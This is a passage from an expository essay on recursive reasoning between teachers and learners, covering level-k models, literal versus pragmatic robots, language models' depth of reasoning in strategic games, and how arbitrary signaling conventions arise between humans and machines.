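The first row is the pattern people showed with rectangles, where they marked opposite corners. It is good evidence of helpful teaching, but one round and full convergence give the same number here. The second row would be a better test of how deeply people reason. Each of the three pairs that fit this segment leaves a literal learner with two possibilities, so a teacher who reasons only once has no preference among them, however greedy she is. At the fixed point she prefers "first inside, third outside", because the learner knows that she would have marked a clearer pair if she had meant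 the first position alone.

One experimental result suggests that people don't run the full recursion each time. Some participants taught before learning from a teacher's examples, while others went straight to learning. Those who taught first showed all the effects that the model predicts for learners, four in the causal game and three in the rectangle game. The others showed only two in each game. Shafto and colleagues suggest that people who have taught remember which examples suit which ideas, and can later use that memory instead of working out the answer. If so, a person's apparent depth of reasoning depends partly on their experience with the task.

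Preschool children already make some of these inferences. Shafto and colleagues describe related work in which children explored less after a knowledgeable teacher's demonstration than after seeing the same thing from someone who knew nothing about it. The children seem to reason that a teacher would have shown them anything else worth knowing. To do this, they only have to expect the teacher to be helpful and think once about what the teacher left out, which is far less than an endless regress.

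### When teachers misjudge the learner

A human teacher has to predict what the learner will conclude from her examples. If she is wrong about what the learner currently believes, further rounds of reasoning only build on the mistake. Two studies from 2026 suggest that people often misjudge what the learner believes when the learner is a machine.

*Grounding Insight* (2026) analyzes 816 statements by people who had watched artificial agents learn by trial and error. Observers often mistook exploration for aimlessness and concluded that the agent wasn't learning. They generally judged learning by visible success, although an agent can learn a lot from failed attempts. A teacher who thinks this way may repeat a lesson the agent has already learned.

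Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, built a virtual learner that tries to correct such mistakes. The teacher knows a rule for sorting cards into two bins, for example red in the first and blue in the second. She places one card at a time, and the learner comments after each. The researchers expected teachers to keep showing red and blue cards while forgetting to rule out other explanations, such as shape. The learner estimates what the teacher thinks it has learned. If this differs from what it has actually learned, its comment points out the difference. For example, it may say that she seems to be teaching a rule about shape, but that the rule could still be about color.

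Thirty people taught this learner and two simpler ones that had no model of the teacher's beliefs. The researchers scored each card by how much it could teach the learner compared with the best card available. People chose significantly more informative cards after this learner's two-part comments than after those of either simpler learner. They also rated its feedback as more useful, at 3.62 on average against 3.14 for both simpler learners. But they were no more confident that the learner had understood, and many couldn't tell the three learners apart.

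So a learner can improve the lessons it receives by reasoning about what the teacher thinks it knows. The study is weaker evidence about how people reason, because Callaghan and colleagues never asked teachers what they thought the learner knew. The program inferred these beliefs from the cards by assuming that teachers had two particular biases, but a teacher who hadn't found a good strategy could look much like a biased one.

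### Language models

Researchers have also begun to measure how deeply language models reason about other players. The results depend heavily on whether the model chooses its own depth or has to match a given opponent.

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) gave the two-thirds guessing game to six Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models mostly guessed lower, which Teo reads as deeper reasoning, but there were two exceptions. The largest model guessed 44.4 almost every time, which is exactly two steps down from 100 but less than one step down from 50. The 3-billion-parameter model guessed about 0.9 when its weights were stored with 4-bit precision and 44.5 with 8-bit precision. It is implausible that rounding the weights more coarsely made the model reason all the way to equilibrium, so a low guess by itself is poor evidence of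 depth.

Each model's guesses also clustered at one or two numbers, while people's guesses spread over several levels. Raising the randomness of a model's output widened the clusters without creating new ones. Simulating a group of people with copies of a single model therefore misses the mixture of depths that makes human groups hard to predict. More capable models tend to reason more deeply than people. Teo cites a 2025 experiment by Alekseenko and colleagues in which frontier models guessed around 18 and people around 37.

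In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) asked models to respond to an opponent of a particular level. They pointed out that a model may remember the answers to famous games, and that in some games two different levels lead to the same move. They therefore built four games in which almost every level up to 10 has its own move. In one, players request a number from 50 to 70 and earn a large bonus for requesting exactly 2 less than the opponent. A level-0 player requests 70, a level-1 player 68, a level-2 player 66, and so on.

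When the instructions described how deeply the opponent reasoned, Qwen 3.6, Gemma 4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro chose the right move in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41% to 54% of trials, but its move was within one level of the right one at least 91% of the time. It worked out each best response correctly but tended to stop one step too soon. These models can follow the recursion well past the depth at which most people stop.

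Working out the opponent's level from 30 of its past moves was much harder in some games. Even when those moves were fairly consistent, accuracy ranged from above 80% in the request game to below 3% in a bargaining game. A robot that has to judge a person's depth of reasoning from her behavior faces the same kind of problem, and she is unlikely to be as consistent.

Zhang and Sarkar also compared the models' written reasoning with their moves. Another language model read each text and extracted what the player expected its opponent to do. When the opponent's level was given, the depth of reasoning in the text matched the depth of the move almost everywhere. When the models had to infer the level, the two depths differed at the extremes, even with consistent opponents. Against a level-0 opponent, the models identified the level correctly in writing, then played several steps too deep. Against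 a level-9 opponent, they again identified the level correctly, but played the level-0 move in 64 of 80 trials.

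## What happens when human and robot reason to different depths?

A robot that interprets a person's behavior has to assume something about how deeply she reasons. If it takes her literally when she is teaching, it learns less than she is trying to convey, and if it expects teaching when she is just doing the task, it reads messages into her behavior that she never intended. Milli and Dragan asked which mistake is worse and proved a result for every game with a shared payoff.

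### A ranking of four pairs

Write U(H, R) for the payoff that the human strategy H and the robot strategy R earn together. The payoff could be the reward from a finished job or the accuracy of the robot's inference. Milli and Dragan make two assumptions:

- Each robot makes a best response to the human it expects, so no other robot earns more with Hk than Rk does.
- Each human at least improves on the level below, so Hk+1 earns no less with Rk than Hk does.

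The second assumption is weaker than a best response. It allows the human to make any mistakes she likes, as long as thinking about the robot doesn't leave her worse off. From these assumptions it follows that

U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1)

The proof takes one step for each inequality. R1 is the best response to H1, so it earns at least as much with her as R0 does. H1 improves on H0 when the robot is R0. R0 is the best response to H0, so it earns at least as much with her as R1 does. The same argument works for any two neighboring levels.

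The order makes sense if we ask which partner is right about the other. The robot is right about the human in the first and third pairs, and the human is right about the robot in the second. In the last pair, neither is right, because the robot expects to be taught and the human isn't thinking about the robot.

### What a mismatch costs on the path

To quantify the ranking, let the payoff be the natural logarithm of the probability the robot assigns to the true hypothesis, averaged over the two hypotheses. A robot that is always certain of the truth scores 0, and one that always stays at 50–50 scores −0.693. Bayes' rule is a best response under this payoff because reporting its true posterior maximizes the robot's expected log score.

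Take H0 and R1. If grass is forbidden, she walks on the pavement and R1 gives the truth a probability of 4/5. If grass is allowed, she walks on it half the time, and the robot is then certain of the truth, which scores 0. The other half of the time she takes the pavement, and the truth gets only 1/5. The average is

½ × ln(4/5) + ¼ × ln(1/5) = −0.514

In the order of the ranking, the four pairs score −0.313, −0.340, −0.477 and −0.514.

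With a literal human, the robot does worse the more deeply it reasons. Rk takes pavement to mean "forbidden" with probability 1 − 1/(2k + 3), so the payoff is

U(H0, Rk) = ½ × ln(1 − 1/(2k + 3)) − ¼ × ln(2k + 3)

The first term approaches 0, but the second falls without bound.

| Robot | With H0 | With H1 | With an equally deep human, Hk |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | −0.477 | −0.340 | −0.477 |
| R1 | −0.514 | −0.313 | −0.313 |
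| R2 | −0.564 | −0.320 | −0.239 |
| R6 | −0.712 | −0.373 | −0.131 |
| R49 | −1.159 | −0.582 | −0.028 |

From R6 on, a robot paired with a literal human would do better to ignore her and stay at 50–50. With H1, scores also fall as the robot gets deeper than R1, but much more slowly, and R125 is the first robot to score below guessing. Scores keep improving with depth only in the last column, where the human's depth increases along with the robot's.

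These losses depend on the payoff. By the transmission index, the literal human scores 0.667 with R0 and 0.70 with R1, so the last inequality fails. A robot can raise its score on that index by exaggerating its confidence whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, so Bayes' rule is not a best response to it. If only the robot's best guess counts, R0 and R1 do equally well, because both guess "forbidden" when they see her on the pavement. Too much confidence is therefore harmful only if the robot acts on it, for example by planning a long detour around the lawn without asking first.

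### What the ranking leaves open

Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal robot is more robust and may be the safer choice. However, the ranking compares two mistakes made with different people. R0 does better with H1 than R1 does with H0, partly because H1 gives any robot better information. Since a designer can choose the robot but not the person, the relevant measure is how much the wrong robot loses compared with the right one for the same person. The theorem doesn't show whether that loss is larger with H0 or H1.

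On the path, R1 loses 0.037 with a literal human, and R0 loses 0.027 with a pedagogic one. For a designer who doesn't know which kind of human the robot will meet, R1 is the better choice if more than 57% of humans are pedagogic.

The balance is quite different in the block-building game of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac. There, a literal human who wants the second shape starts at the side half the time, and one who wants the first shape always does. Suppose the first shape has a prior of 0.3 instead of 0.2. The literal robot still builds the second shape every time, whatever she does. The chances of ending up with the right shape are:

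| | Literal robot, R0 | Pragmatic robot, R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human, H1 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Literal human, H0 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The four values follow the ranking. With a human who teaches, the literal robot succeeds 30 percentage points less often than the pragmatic one, but with a literal human, the pragmatic robot succeeds only 5 points less often than the literal one. If half of all people teach, the pragmatic robot succeeds 82.5% of the time and the literal one 70%.

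The assumption that the human improves also fails in the version of the gravel example where people who may use the grass nearly always do, because reasoning about the robot makes the human spread her choices too widely. When grass is allowed, H1 takes a hard surface 3.7% of the time, compared with 2.0% for H0. H1 and R0 have an average log score of −0.083, compared with −0.048 for H0 and R0. H0 and R1 score −0.051 and H1 and R1 score −0.080, so the pair ranked last scores higher than the pair ranked first.

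### People who were asked to teach

Milli and Dragan then tested the two robots on demonstrations by real people. The demonstrations came from an experiment in *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) with 60 participants recruited online. Each participant moved a figure across a grid to a goal worth 10 points. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each color was either safe or lost the participant 2 points per step. These combinations gave eight possible reward functions, and every participant played all eight, knowing each time which colors were safe.

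One group earned money only for their own points. The other group was told that someone would watch their demonstration and use it to cross a different grid. These participants also received that person's points as a bonus, so they had a reason to teach. Ho and colleagues excluded two people for missing data, which left 464 demonstrations.

People who were teaching visited a greater variety of safe colors than the other group and often walked back and forth over safe tiles. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the other group, but earned just as many points. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes nothing about teaching, recovered the rewards better from their demonstrations than from the other group's.

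Milli and Dragan's robots started with equal belief in all eight reward functions. The literal robot assumed that people usually choose actions that lead to more points, with some noise. The pragmatic robot assumed that people also value each increase in the literal robot's belief in the true reward function. These models, and the settings for them, came from Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*. After watching a demonstration, each robot named the reward function it considered most probable, and its score was the share it got right. Milli and Dragan's bar chart doesn't print the exact accuracies, but they report how the pairs ranked:

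| Human | Robot | Rank in theory | Rank with real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked to teach | Pragmatic | 1 | 2 |
| Asked to teach | Literal | 2 | 1 |
| Not asked to teach | Literal | 3 | 3 |
| Not asked to teach | Pragmatic | 4 | 4 |

As the theorem predicts, the literal robot did significantly better with people who were teaching than the pragmatic robot did with people who weren't. Surprisingly, even with people who were teaching, the literal robot did slightly better than the pragmatic robot, which was designed for them, though this difference was not significant. The pragmatic robot did better when Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated teachers who followed its model exactly, so it lost its advantage because real teachers differed from the model.

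In her thesis, *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, Milli (2022) treats this as a reason to keep the simpler assumption that people choose actions for their reward, even when they may be teaching. The experiment supports her conclusion for this model of teaching, but less clearly for pragmatic robots in general. Ho and colleagues chose the model's settings so that simulated routes looked similar to people's, which is a fairly loose fit. The participants were also teaching another person instead of a robot, and they never saw what their learner had understood.

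### Teachers who are sometimes literal

Milli and Dragan suspected that some of the people asked to teach had simply done the task, so they checked whether the literal or the pedagogic model fitted each person better. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who were not asked to teach, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those who were. When 70% of simulated teachers followed the pedagogic model and the rest were literal, the pragmatic robot's accuracy dropped by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed.

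A second model lets a person switch between the two within a single walk, taking each step pedagogically with some fixed probability and literally otherwise. The probability that best fit the whole group was 0.5, and the pragmatic robot was still 97% accurate with simulated teachers who used that value. But the best-fitting values for individuals tended to fall into two clusters, and accuracy fell to 90% again when the simulated teachers varied in this way. Differences between people therefore reduced accuracy more than the average person being only half pedagogic.

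Even a mixture with 1% or 99% pedagogic steps predicted people's behavior far better than either pure model. This suggests that each pure model assigns almost no probability to some steps people took. A single such step can drastically lower a model's score, and adding 1% of the other model is enough to prevent this.

Still, mixed teachers explain only part of the result. In these simulations, a pragmatic robot with 90% accuracy would have beaten the literal one. People must therefore have departed from the model in other ways that hurt the pragmatic robot more, but Milli and Dragan don't know what they were.

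### Better predictions, worse inferences

Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pragmatic robot by giving it the mixture model, which predicts people much better, but the robot's inferences were no more accurate. They describe the idea as having the robot estimate how pedagogic each person is, but the results they plot assume the same mixing probability for everyone. Those results are therefore weaker evidence against a robot that adapts to each individual.

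Milli and Dragan give a small example to explain how a better predictor can be worse at inference. Suppose a robot watches what a person fetches and infers whether she wants soup or salad. (The original uses abstract labels.) On three occasions she wanted soup, and she fetched a pot twice and a knife once. On six occasions she wanted salad, and she fetched a knife twice and a bowl four times. Two models assign these probabilities:

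| | Pot | Knife | Bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models, if she wants soup | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 1, if she wants salad | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2, if she wants salad | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 predicts her better, because it gives the nine choices together four times the probability that Model 2 does. But the pot and the bowl give the answer away under both models, so only the three knives test the robot's inference. If the robot starts with equal priors, a knife tells it nothing under Model 1, and the probability it gives to all three correct answers together is (1/2)³, or 0.125. Under Model 2, a knife means salad with probability 2/3, which gives 1/3 × (2/3)², or 0.148. (Milli and Dragan print an extra factor of 2/3, which would reverse the result.)

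This example works only because the robot's prior is wrong. The human wanted salad twice as often as soup, but the robot assumed they were equally likely, and Model 2's mistake happens to compensate for this. With the correct priors of 1/3 for soup and 2/3 for salad, Model 1 would score 0.148 and Model 2 would score 0.128, so Model 1, the better predictor, would also be better at inference.

Better predictions don't guarantee better inferences, even when the prior is right. A robot could learn to predict which side of the pavement a person walks on, which would greatly improve its predictions but wouldn't help it infer whether grass is allowed. That improvement could easily outweigh a mistake about how often the person walks on the grass, so the robot's overall predictive accuracy wouldn't reveal the mistake. Milli and Dragan suggest fitting the model directly to the accuracy of the inferences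 instead, but they note that this is a harder optimization problem.

### Where pragmatic learners did better

Before Milli and Dragan's study, Ho and colleagues had shown the same 464 demonstrations to human observers, who judged which colors were safe. They told some observers that the demonstrator was trying to show them this, and told others only that they would be watching a partner. Two people judged each demonstration under each instruction.

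The odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times as high when the demonstrator had been teaching as when they had only been doing the task. Expecting to be taught also raised the odds, but only by a factor of 1.14, which was barely significant. The researchers found no interaction between the two effects, so they had no evidence that expecting teaching hurt observers when the demonstrator was only doing the task. The same expectation did hurt the pragmatic robot. People may have a better model of human teachers than the robot did, but being told to expect teaching may also just have made them pay closer attention.

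Two artificial agents can do much better together when both are trained to be clear. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) used simulated robot arms that arrange three blocks into 35 configurations. Suppose the goal is for the blue and green blocks to be together, but green starts close to red and blue is far away. Moving the blue block to the green one would also put it near the red one, so a good teacher moves the green block to the blue one instead.

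The pedagogical teacher in this study earns an extra reward during training whenever it can work out its own goal from its own movements. The pragmatic learner gets the same kind of reward for its own movements. In a set of ambiguous situations, the pedagogical teacher's demonstrations were ambiguous 9% of the time, compared with 64% for a naive teacher. The researchers scored each pair by multiplying how often the learner inferred the teacher's goal by how often it could reach the goals it was given:

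| Teacher | Learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Literal | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Naive | Pragmatic | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Pedagogical | Literal | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Pedagogical | Pragmatic | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

With few demonstrations, a pedagogical teacher and a pragmatic learner scored four times as high as a naive teacher and a literal learner. A pragmatic learner with a naive teacher also did much better than a literal learner with a pedagogical teacher, which seems to reverse Milli and Dragan's ranking.

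It isn't a counterexample, because this pragmatic learner is not R1. The learner doesn't assume that anyone is teaching it, and Caselles-Dupré and colleagues point out that neither agent has a model of the other. The learner's extra reward also made it better at the task itself. With a naive teacher and 100 demonstrations per goal, it reached 85% of its goals, compared with 50% for the literal learner. The study is good evidence that training both sides to be clear reduces the number of demonstrations needed. Like the ChefWorld results, it doesn't show how a pragmatic robot would cope with a person who behaves differently than it expects.

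Tests with people who could see the machine's guesses come closer to that situation. In *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (2020), 55 people tried to get two machines to reproduce a pattern by placing a few of its symbols on a grid. After every symbol, the machine showed its current guess. The literal machine treated all programs that fitted the symbols as equally likely. The pragmatic machine assumed the person was choosing symbols to inform the literal one. People needed fewer examples with the pragmatic machine, according to *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* (2023).

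*The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis* (2023) repeated the comparison with regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of text strings. Five participants blamed themselves when they failed with the literal machine, but all five conveyed the same pattern to the pragmatic machine. Participants tended to start with strings that fitted the pattern, and they found it harder to think of useful strings that didn't. The pragmatic machine could learn a lot from strings that fitted, while the literal one needed strings that didn't fit to narrow down its guesses.

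Full recursive reasoning can be too slow for live use. For a set of 3,500 regular expressions, *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* (2024) replaced it with a precomputed ranking of programs, and people worked well with the resulting machine.

These studies are more encouraging for pragmatic machines than Milli and Dragan's, but they also used a weaker literal machine for comparison. R0 accounts for the fact that a literal human with many options is less likely to pick any particular one, so it already favors hypotheses that few data fit. The literal machine in the program studies doesn't make this adjustment. Live feedback probably mattered too, because a person who sees a wrong guess can add another example or change her approach. In Milli and Dragan's test, the robot made its inference after the demonstration was over.

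### Estimating a partner's depth

A robot that doesn't know how deeply a person reasons can hedge by responding as if people were a mix of types. If it expects half of the people on the path to be literal and half to be pedagogic, its log score is only 0.007 below the best possible with H0 and 0.009 below with H1. A robot that assumes the wrong type falls short by about three to five times as much. Hedging works well here, but the designer needs to know the mix and have a good model of each type.

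Another option is to estimate the partner's depth from their behavior. Control engineers have used level-k models for this, mostly for vehicles. *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019) points out that a controller with a fixed level may behave poorly unless its partner is exactly one level below it. *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (2021) therefore infers drivers' levels together with their reward functions. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) applies a similar idea to a human and a robot who control the same system. In its model, the literal human plans as if the robot contributed nothing, and the first level of robot responds to that human. The controller estimates the actual human's behavior while the two work.

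Such an estimator may need to consider only a few levels. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) describes simulations of repeated rock-paper-scissors and negotiation in which reasoning beyond level 2 brought no significant benefit.

*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests adaptive agents built on the language model Llama 3.3 70B. The agents have orders 0, 1 and 2, which work like the levels of a level-k model. The researchers call two agents aligned if their orders differ by exactly one, because the deeper agent then predicts the other correctly. If we count H0, R0, H1 and R1 as orders 0 to 3, the first three pairs in Milli and Dragan's ranking are aligned and the last pair is not.

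In their simplest game, two agents each choose A or B for 15 rounds and earn 5 points whenever their choices differ. The agents start with the same choice. Two order-1 agents then fail in every round, because each keeps its choice, expecting the other to switch. In the version where agents remember only the previous round, every aligned pair earned the maximum of 75 points and every misaligned pair earned 0.

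The adaptive agent imagines three partners, with orders 0, 1 and 2, and has each of them predict the real partner's next move. One version trusts whichever imagined partner has made the fewest mistakes. The other gives each imagined partner a weight, which it multiplies by 1/e (about 0.37) after every mistake, and then picks one at random in proportion to the weights. The adaptive agent then chooses the move that fits best with the prediction. The researchers also tested it in a version of the cooking game Overcooked, where two agents prepare and deliver onion soup:

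| Pair | Points in the choice game (maximum 75) | Steps to deliver the soup (limit 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed orders, misaligned | 0 | 84–100 |
| Fixed orders, aligned | 75 | 44–51 |
| Fewest mistakes, with a fixed-order partner | 70–75 | 44–52 |
| Weighted, with a fixed-order partner | 70–73 | 46–58 |
| Fewest mistakes, with a copy of itself | 0 | 51 |
| Weighted, with a copy of itself | 68 | 51 |

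Both versions quickly adjusted to partners with a fixed order. But two copies of the version that uses the order with the fewest mistakes failed completely in the choice game, presumably because they kept revising their estimates in step with each other. The randomness in the weighted version breaks this symmetry. The same problem could occur when a person is also adapting to the robot, so a robot that estimates her depth may need to include some randomness or change its estimate slowly.

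The benefit was also smaller with more varied partners. In the cooking game, the best adaptive agent needed an average of 48 steps across several kinds of partner, compared with 56 for the best fixed order. But an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, with no explicit model of its partner's depth, needed only 49. Depth also matters less when several responses would work. When Mu and colleagues added a third option to the choice game and made the agents' choices more random, misaligned pairs earned 41 to 66 points and aligned pairs 47 to 74.

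None of these tests had human partners, and all of them were easier than learning what a person wants, because both agents knew the goal and each could check its prediction against the partner's next move. In the path example, the robot doesn't know whether grass is allowed, which makes depth hard to identify. Suppose it sees people walk on the grass on 3/8 of all lawns. They could be pedagogic humans in a town where half the lawns allow it, or literal humans in a town where three-quarters do. The robot couldn't tell which from more observations of the same kind. It would have to find out afterwards what the rule had been on at least some of the lawns.

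### Making the robot easier to teach

Milli and Dragan suggest that designers could build simpler robots that people find easier to teach, instead of robots that expect good teaching. On the path, going from H0 to H1 while the robot stays literal raises the log score by 0.137, and then making the robot pragmatic adds only 0.027. A literal robot also gives the human something stable to reason about, because its interpretation doesn't depend on what it thinks she is trying to do.

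A robot may help people teach it by showing them what it has or hasn't understood, as Callaghan and colleagues' virtual learner did with its comments. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) compares three ways for a real robot arm to request demonstrations. It can simply ask, first perform the task as it currently understands it, or explain which features of the task it needs to learn about. The study then trains the same standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm on each set of demonstrations, so the comparison measures how much each kind of request improves the teaching.

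A person might follow a robot's requests without becoming a better teacher. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) uses a design that can detect this. Its 26 participants first gave ten demonstrations they thought would most help a simulated robot arm. They then taught with the robot's guidance, gave ten more demonstrations without it, and finally taught a related task on which they had never received guidance.

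## Can an optimal solution be a code no human would use?

A robot can reason to the right depth and still misread a person because they use different codes. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a human presses a blue or a red button to ask a robot for a blue or a red object. Pressing the button that matches the object seems the obvious code, but the reverse can work too. If the human expects the robot to fetch the red object when she presses blue, she should press blue whenever she wants red, and the robot is right to interpret her that way. Once both use this code, neither can do better by switching alone.

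In this model, the crossed pairing works as well as the obvious one. If the right object is worth 1, the wrong one 0, and the human's rationality β is 5, she gets the right object 99.3% of the time when she and the robot both use the same pairing. There is also a third solution, in which the robot ignores the buttons, so she has no reason to prefer one, and it fetches the right object half the time. If she uses the obvious pairing and the robot uses the crossed one, she gets the right object 0.7% of the time.

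### Signals without a meaning of their own

The philosopher David Lewis analyzed such problems in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) describes his example of a sexton who hangs zero, one or two lanterns in a belfry to tell Paul Revere whether enemy soldiers are staying home, coming by land or coming by sea. The six ways to match the three signals to the three situations all work equally well. Lewis made this arbitrariness part of his definition of a convention, which requires some other regularity that everyone would want to follow if nearly everyone else did.

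These signaling games also have equilibria that convey nothing, like the one in which the robot ignores the buttons. *Game theoretic pragmatics under conflicting and common interests* looks for arguments that would select only the efficient equilibrium. Such an argument would rule out a sexton who hangs one lantern every night, but it would not rule out any of the six perfect codes.

Reasoning about the payoffs can't break the tie. Under John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's theory of how rational players choose among equilibria, two friends who could meet at either of two equally good restaurants should pick one at random. People often do better by choosing an option that stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. When he asked people when and where they would meet a friend in New York City if they couldn't communicate beforehand, most chose noon at Grand Central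 Station. Fisac and colleagues expect that robots will have to take focal points into account to work well with people.

A focal point helps only if both sides notice the same one and expect each other to act on it. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objects that an option's prominence gives me no reason to choose it unless I can assume that others will. Brian Skyrms showed that codes can emerge from repeated play without any focal point, with chance deciding which code emerges. *On Salience and Signalling in Sender-Receiver Games* (LaCroix, 2019) simulated cases in between, where small accidental differences in prominence grew as the players learned. This helped them settle on a code faster and avoid using one signal for several situations. But a person meeting a robot for the first time has no such practice, so she depends on whatever they already share.

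### Eight meals

Suppose a human wants one of eight meals, and before the robot starts cooking she takes three steps, each to the left or to the right. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 routes, so she can give each meal its own route. She can do this in 8! = 40,320 ways, and each of these codes gets her the right meal every time.

Now suppose she and the robot each pick one of these codes at random. For any meal she wants, the robot is equally likely to take her route to mean any of the eight, so they succeed one time in eight on average. The robot would do as well by ignoring her. In 37% of pairings, the two codes don't agree on a single meal.

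All the perfect codes earn the maximum payoff, so the payoff can't rank them. Making steps to the left slightly tiring would not help by itself, because every perfect code uses all eight routes and so takes the same effort on average if the meals are equally likely. If some meals are more popular, the best codes give the easiest routes to the most popular meals. But three routes have exactly one step to the left and three have exactly two, so 3! × 3! = 36 codes still tie. Partners who each pick one of these at random agree on four of the eight meals on average.

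A shared habit can also help. Suppose both partners number the meals from 0 to 7 in menu order and read the steps as binary digits. They may still disagree about whether left means 0 or 1 and whether the first step is the most or least significant digit. That leaves only four codes, but if each partner picks one at random, they succeed only 3/8 of the time. This is because the two codes in most mismatched pairs use different steps for every meal.

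### What the shared table prevents

Cooperative inference avoids most of this trouble because both agents start from the same consistency matrix, M. Suppose M has 3 for each button paired with the object of its own color and 2 for each crossed pair. The recursion then settles on pressing blue for the blue object with probability 0.6, or 0.98 at a greediness of λ = 10. The crossed code still solves the equations, but the recursion doesn't reach it from this matrix.

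Yang and colleagues accurately describe cooperative inference as a way to turn one common convention into a more effective one without prior agreement on which data stand for which hypotheses. But the first convention is M itself, which still has to come from somewhere. For an action such as walking on grass, M can come from how people behave when they aren't trying to communicate. Lanterns in a belfry have no such ordinary use from which to derive M.

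### Where the protection ends

In the eight-meals example, no route suits any meal better than another, so every entry of M is 1. Identical rows stay identical through every division, and at the fixed point the robot gives each meal a probability of 1/8. The recursion hasn't produced an arbitrary code, but the robot learns nothing from her route. The CI is 1/8, the same as for partners who pick codes at random. However, this robot is uncertain and could ask her what she wants, while a robot that has picked its own code is certain and usually wrong.

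Suppose instead that the table is almost symmetric, with entries of 1.005 rather than 1 for the matching buttons and objects, and that the agents use the RSA rule with α = 2. After one round, the human presses blue for blue barely more than half the time, but after ten rounds, the probability is 99.4%. A robot that reasons this deeply would be nearly certain of a code that a person who reasons once only slightly favors. If the two sides also disagree about which pairing has the slight advantage, deeper reasoning makes them confident of opposite codes, as greediness did with the teal and turquoise tiles.

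A planner loses this protection if it maximizes the joint payoff without starting from literal behavior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let each player's strategy be any function of what that player has observed, and they define the best pair of strategies as the one with the highest value. This definition doesn't favor pairs that a person would find natural. For the eight meals, a planner could return any of the 40,320 codes, and its choice might depend on an incidental detail such as the order in which the program lists the actions. Their experiment was safer because its simulated human responded to a robot that took her literally.

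The model of Fisac and colleagues has no literal starting point either, so both button codes solve it. Fisac and colleagues leave open how to choose between solutions.

The block-building game of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac shows how easily such a code could arise. The human doesn't care where the structure stands, so a literal robot can't infer anything about the shape she wants from the position of her first block. But a joint planner could decide that placing it near the window means one shape and near the door means the other. This code would achieve the same reward as the solution in the paper. It can't arise in the paper's version of the game because Lazarski and Fernández Fisac treat all placements that differ only in position or direction as the same action. They did this for a different reason, to stop equivalent actions from distorting the model of a noisy human.

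Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also measure success against the best joint strategy, whatever its form. In the faster version of their method, the prior agreement lets the human use a series of actions to spell out the strategy she wants the assistant to follow. With eight signals and eight meals, the assistant has 8⁸ (about 17 million) possible strategies, and a sequence of eight signals can name any of them. Two programs can easily share such a code, but a person would have to learn it or look it up.

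### Reversing a literal meaning without an agreement

An unexpected meaning isn't necessarily an arbitrary one. Suppose a teacher wants a learner to pick either a pale blue tile or a pale gray one, and she can say only "pale" or "blue":

| | Pale blue tile | Pale gray tile |
|---|---|---|
| "Pale" | 10 | 9 |
| "Blue" | 9 | 1 |

Taken by itself, "pale" slightly favors the blue tile, with probability 10/19, or 0.53. But "blue" fits the blue tile nine times as well as the gray one, so a helpful teacher has a much better word for the blue tile. The cross ratio is (10 × 1) / (9 × 9), or 0.123, and its square root, 0.351, gives the odds at the fixed point that "pale" means the blue tile. "Pale" therefore means the blue tile with probability 0.26 and the gray one with probability 0.74.

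The reversal doesn't require deep reasoning. A literal teacher says "pale" for the gray tile 90% of the time and for the blue one 53% of the time, so a learner who uses Bayes' rule already lowers the probability of the blue tile to 0.37. Another round of reasoning lowers it to 0.28.

The teacher and the learner can work this out separately, without discussing what "pale" should mean. We can tell an inference like this from an agreed code by asking whether two agents who share only the table would arrive at the same pairing. They would with these words, but they couldn't with eight identical rows, because no rule that uses only the table can treat one route differently from another.

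Many cases lie in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that several philosophers now treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree, which depends partly on how likely a solution is to emerge. With the nearly symmetric buttons, for example, both sides could in theory derive the code, but only from a half-percent difference and after many rounds of reasoning, so for a person the code is practically arbitrary.

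### Private codes in practice

Researchers look for private codes by comparing how well agents do with their usual partners (self-play) and with separately trained partners (cross-play). *ConventionPlay* (2026) defines conventions as compatible based only on payoff, when agents who follow them earn a high return together. According to the review *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), independently trained agents often settle on peculiar conventions that fail in cross-play. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such conventions with attention to objects that stand out in a scene, which strangers can share.

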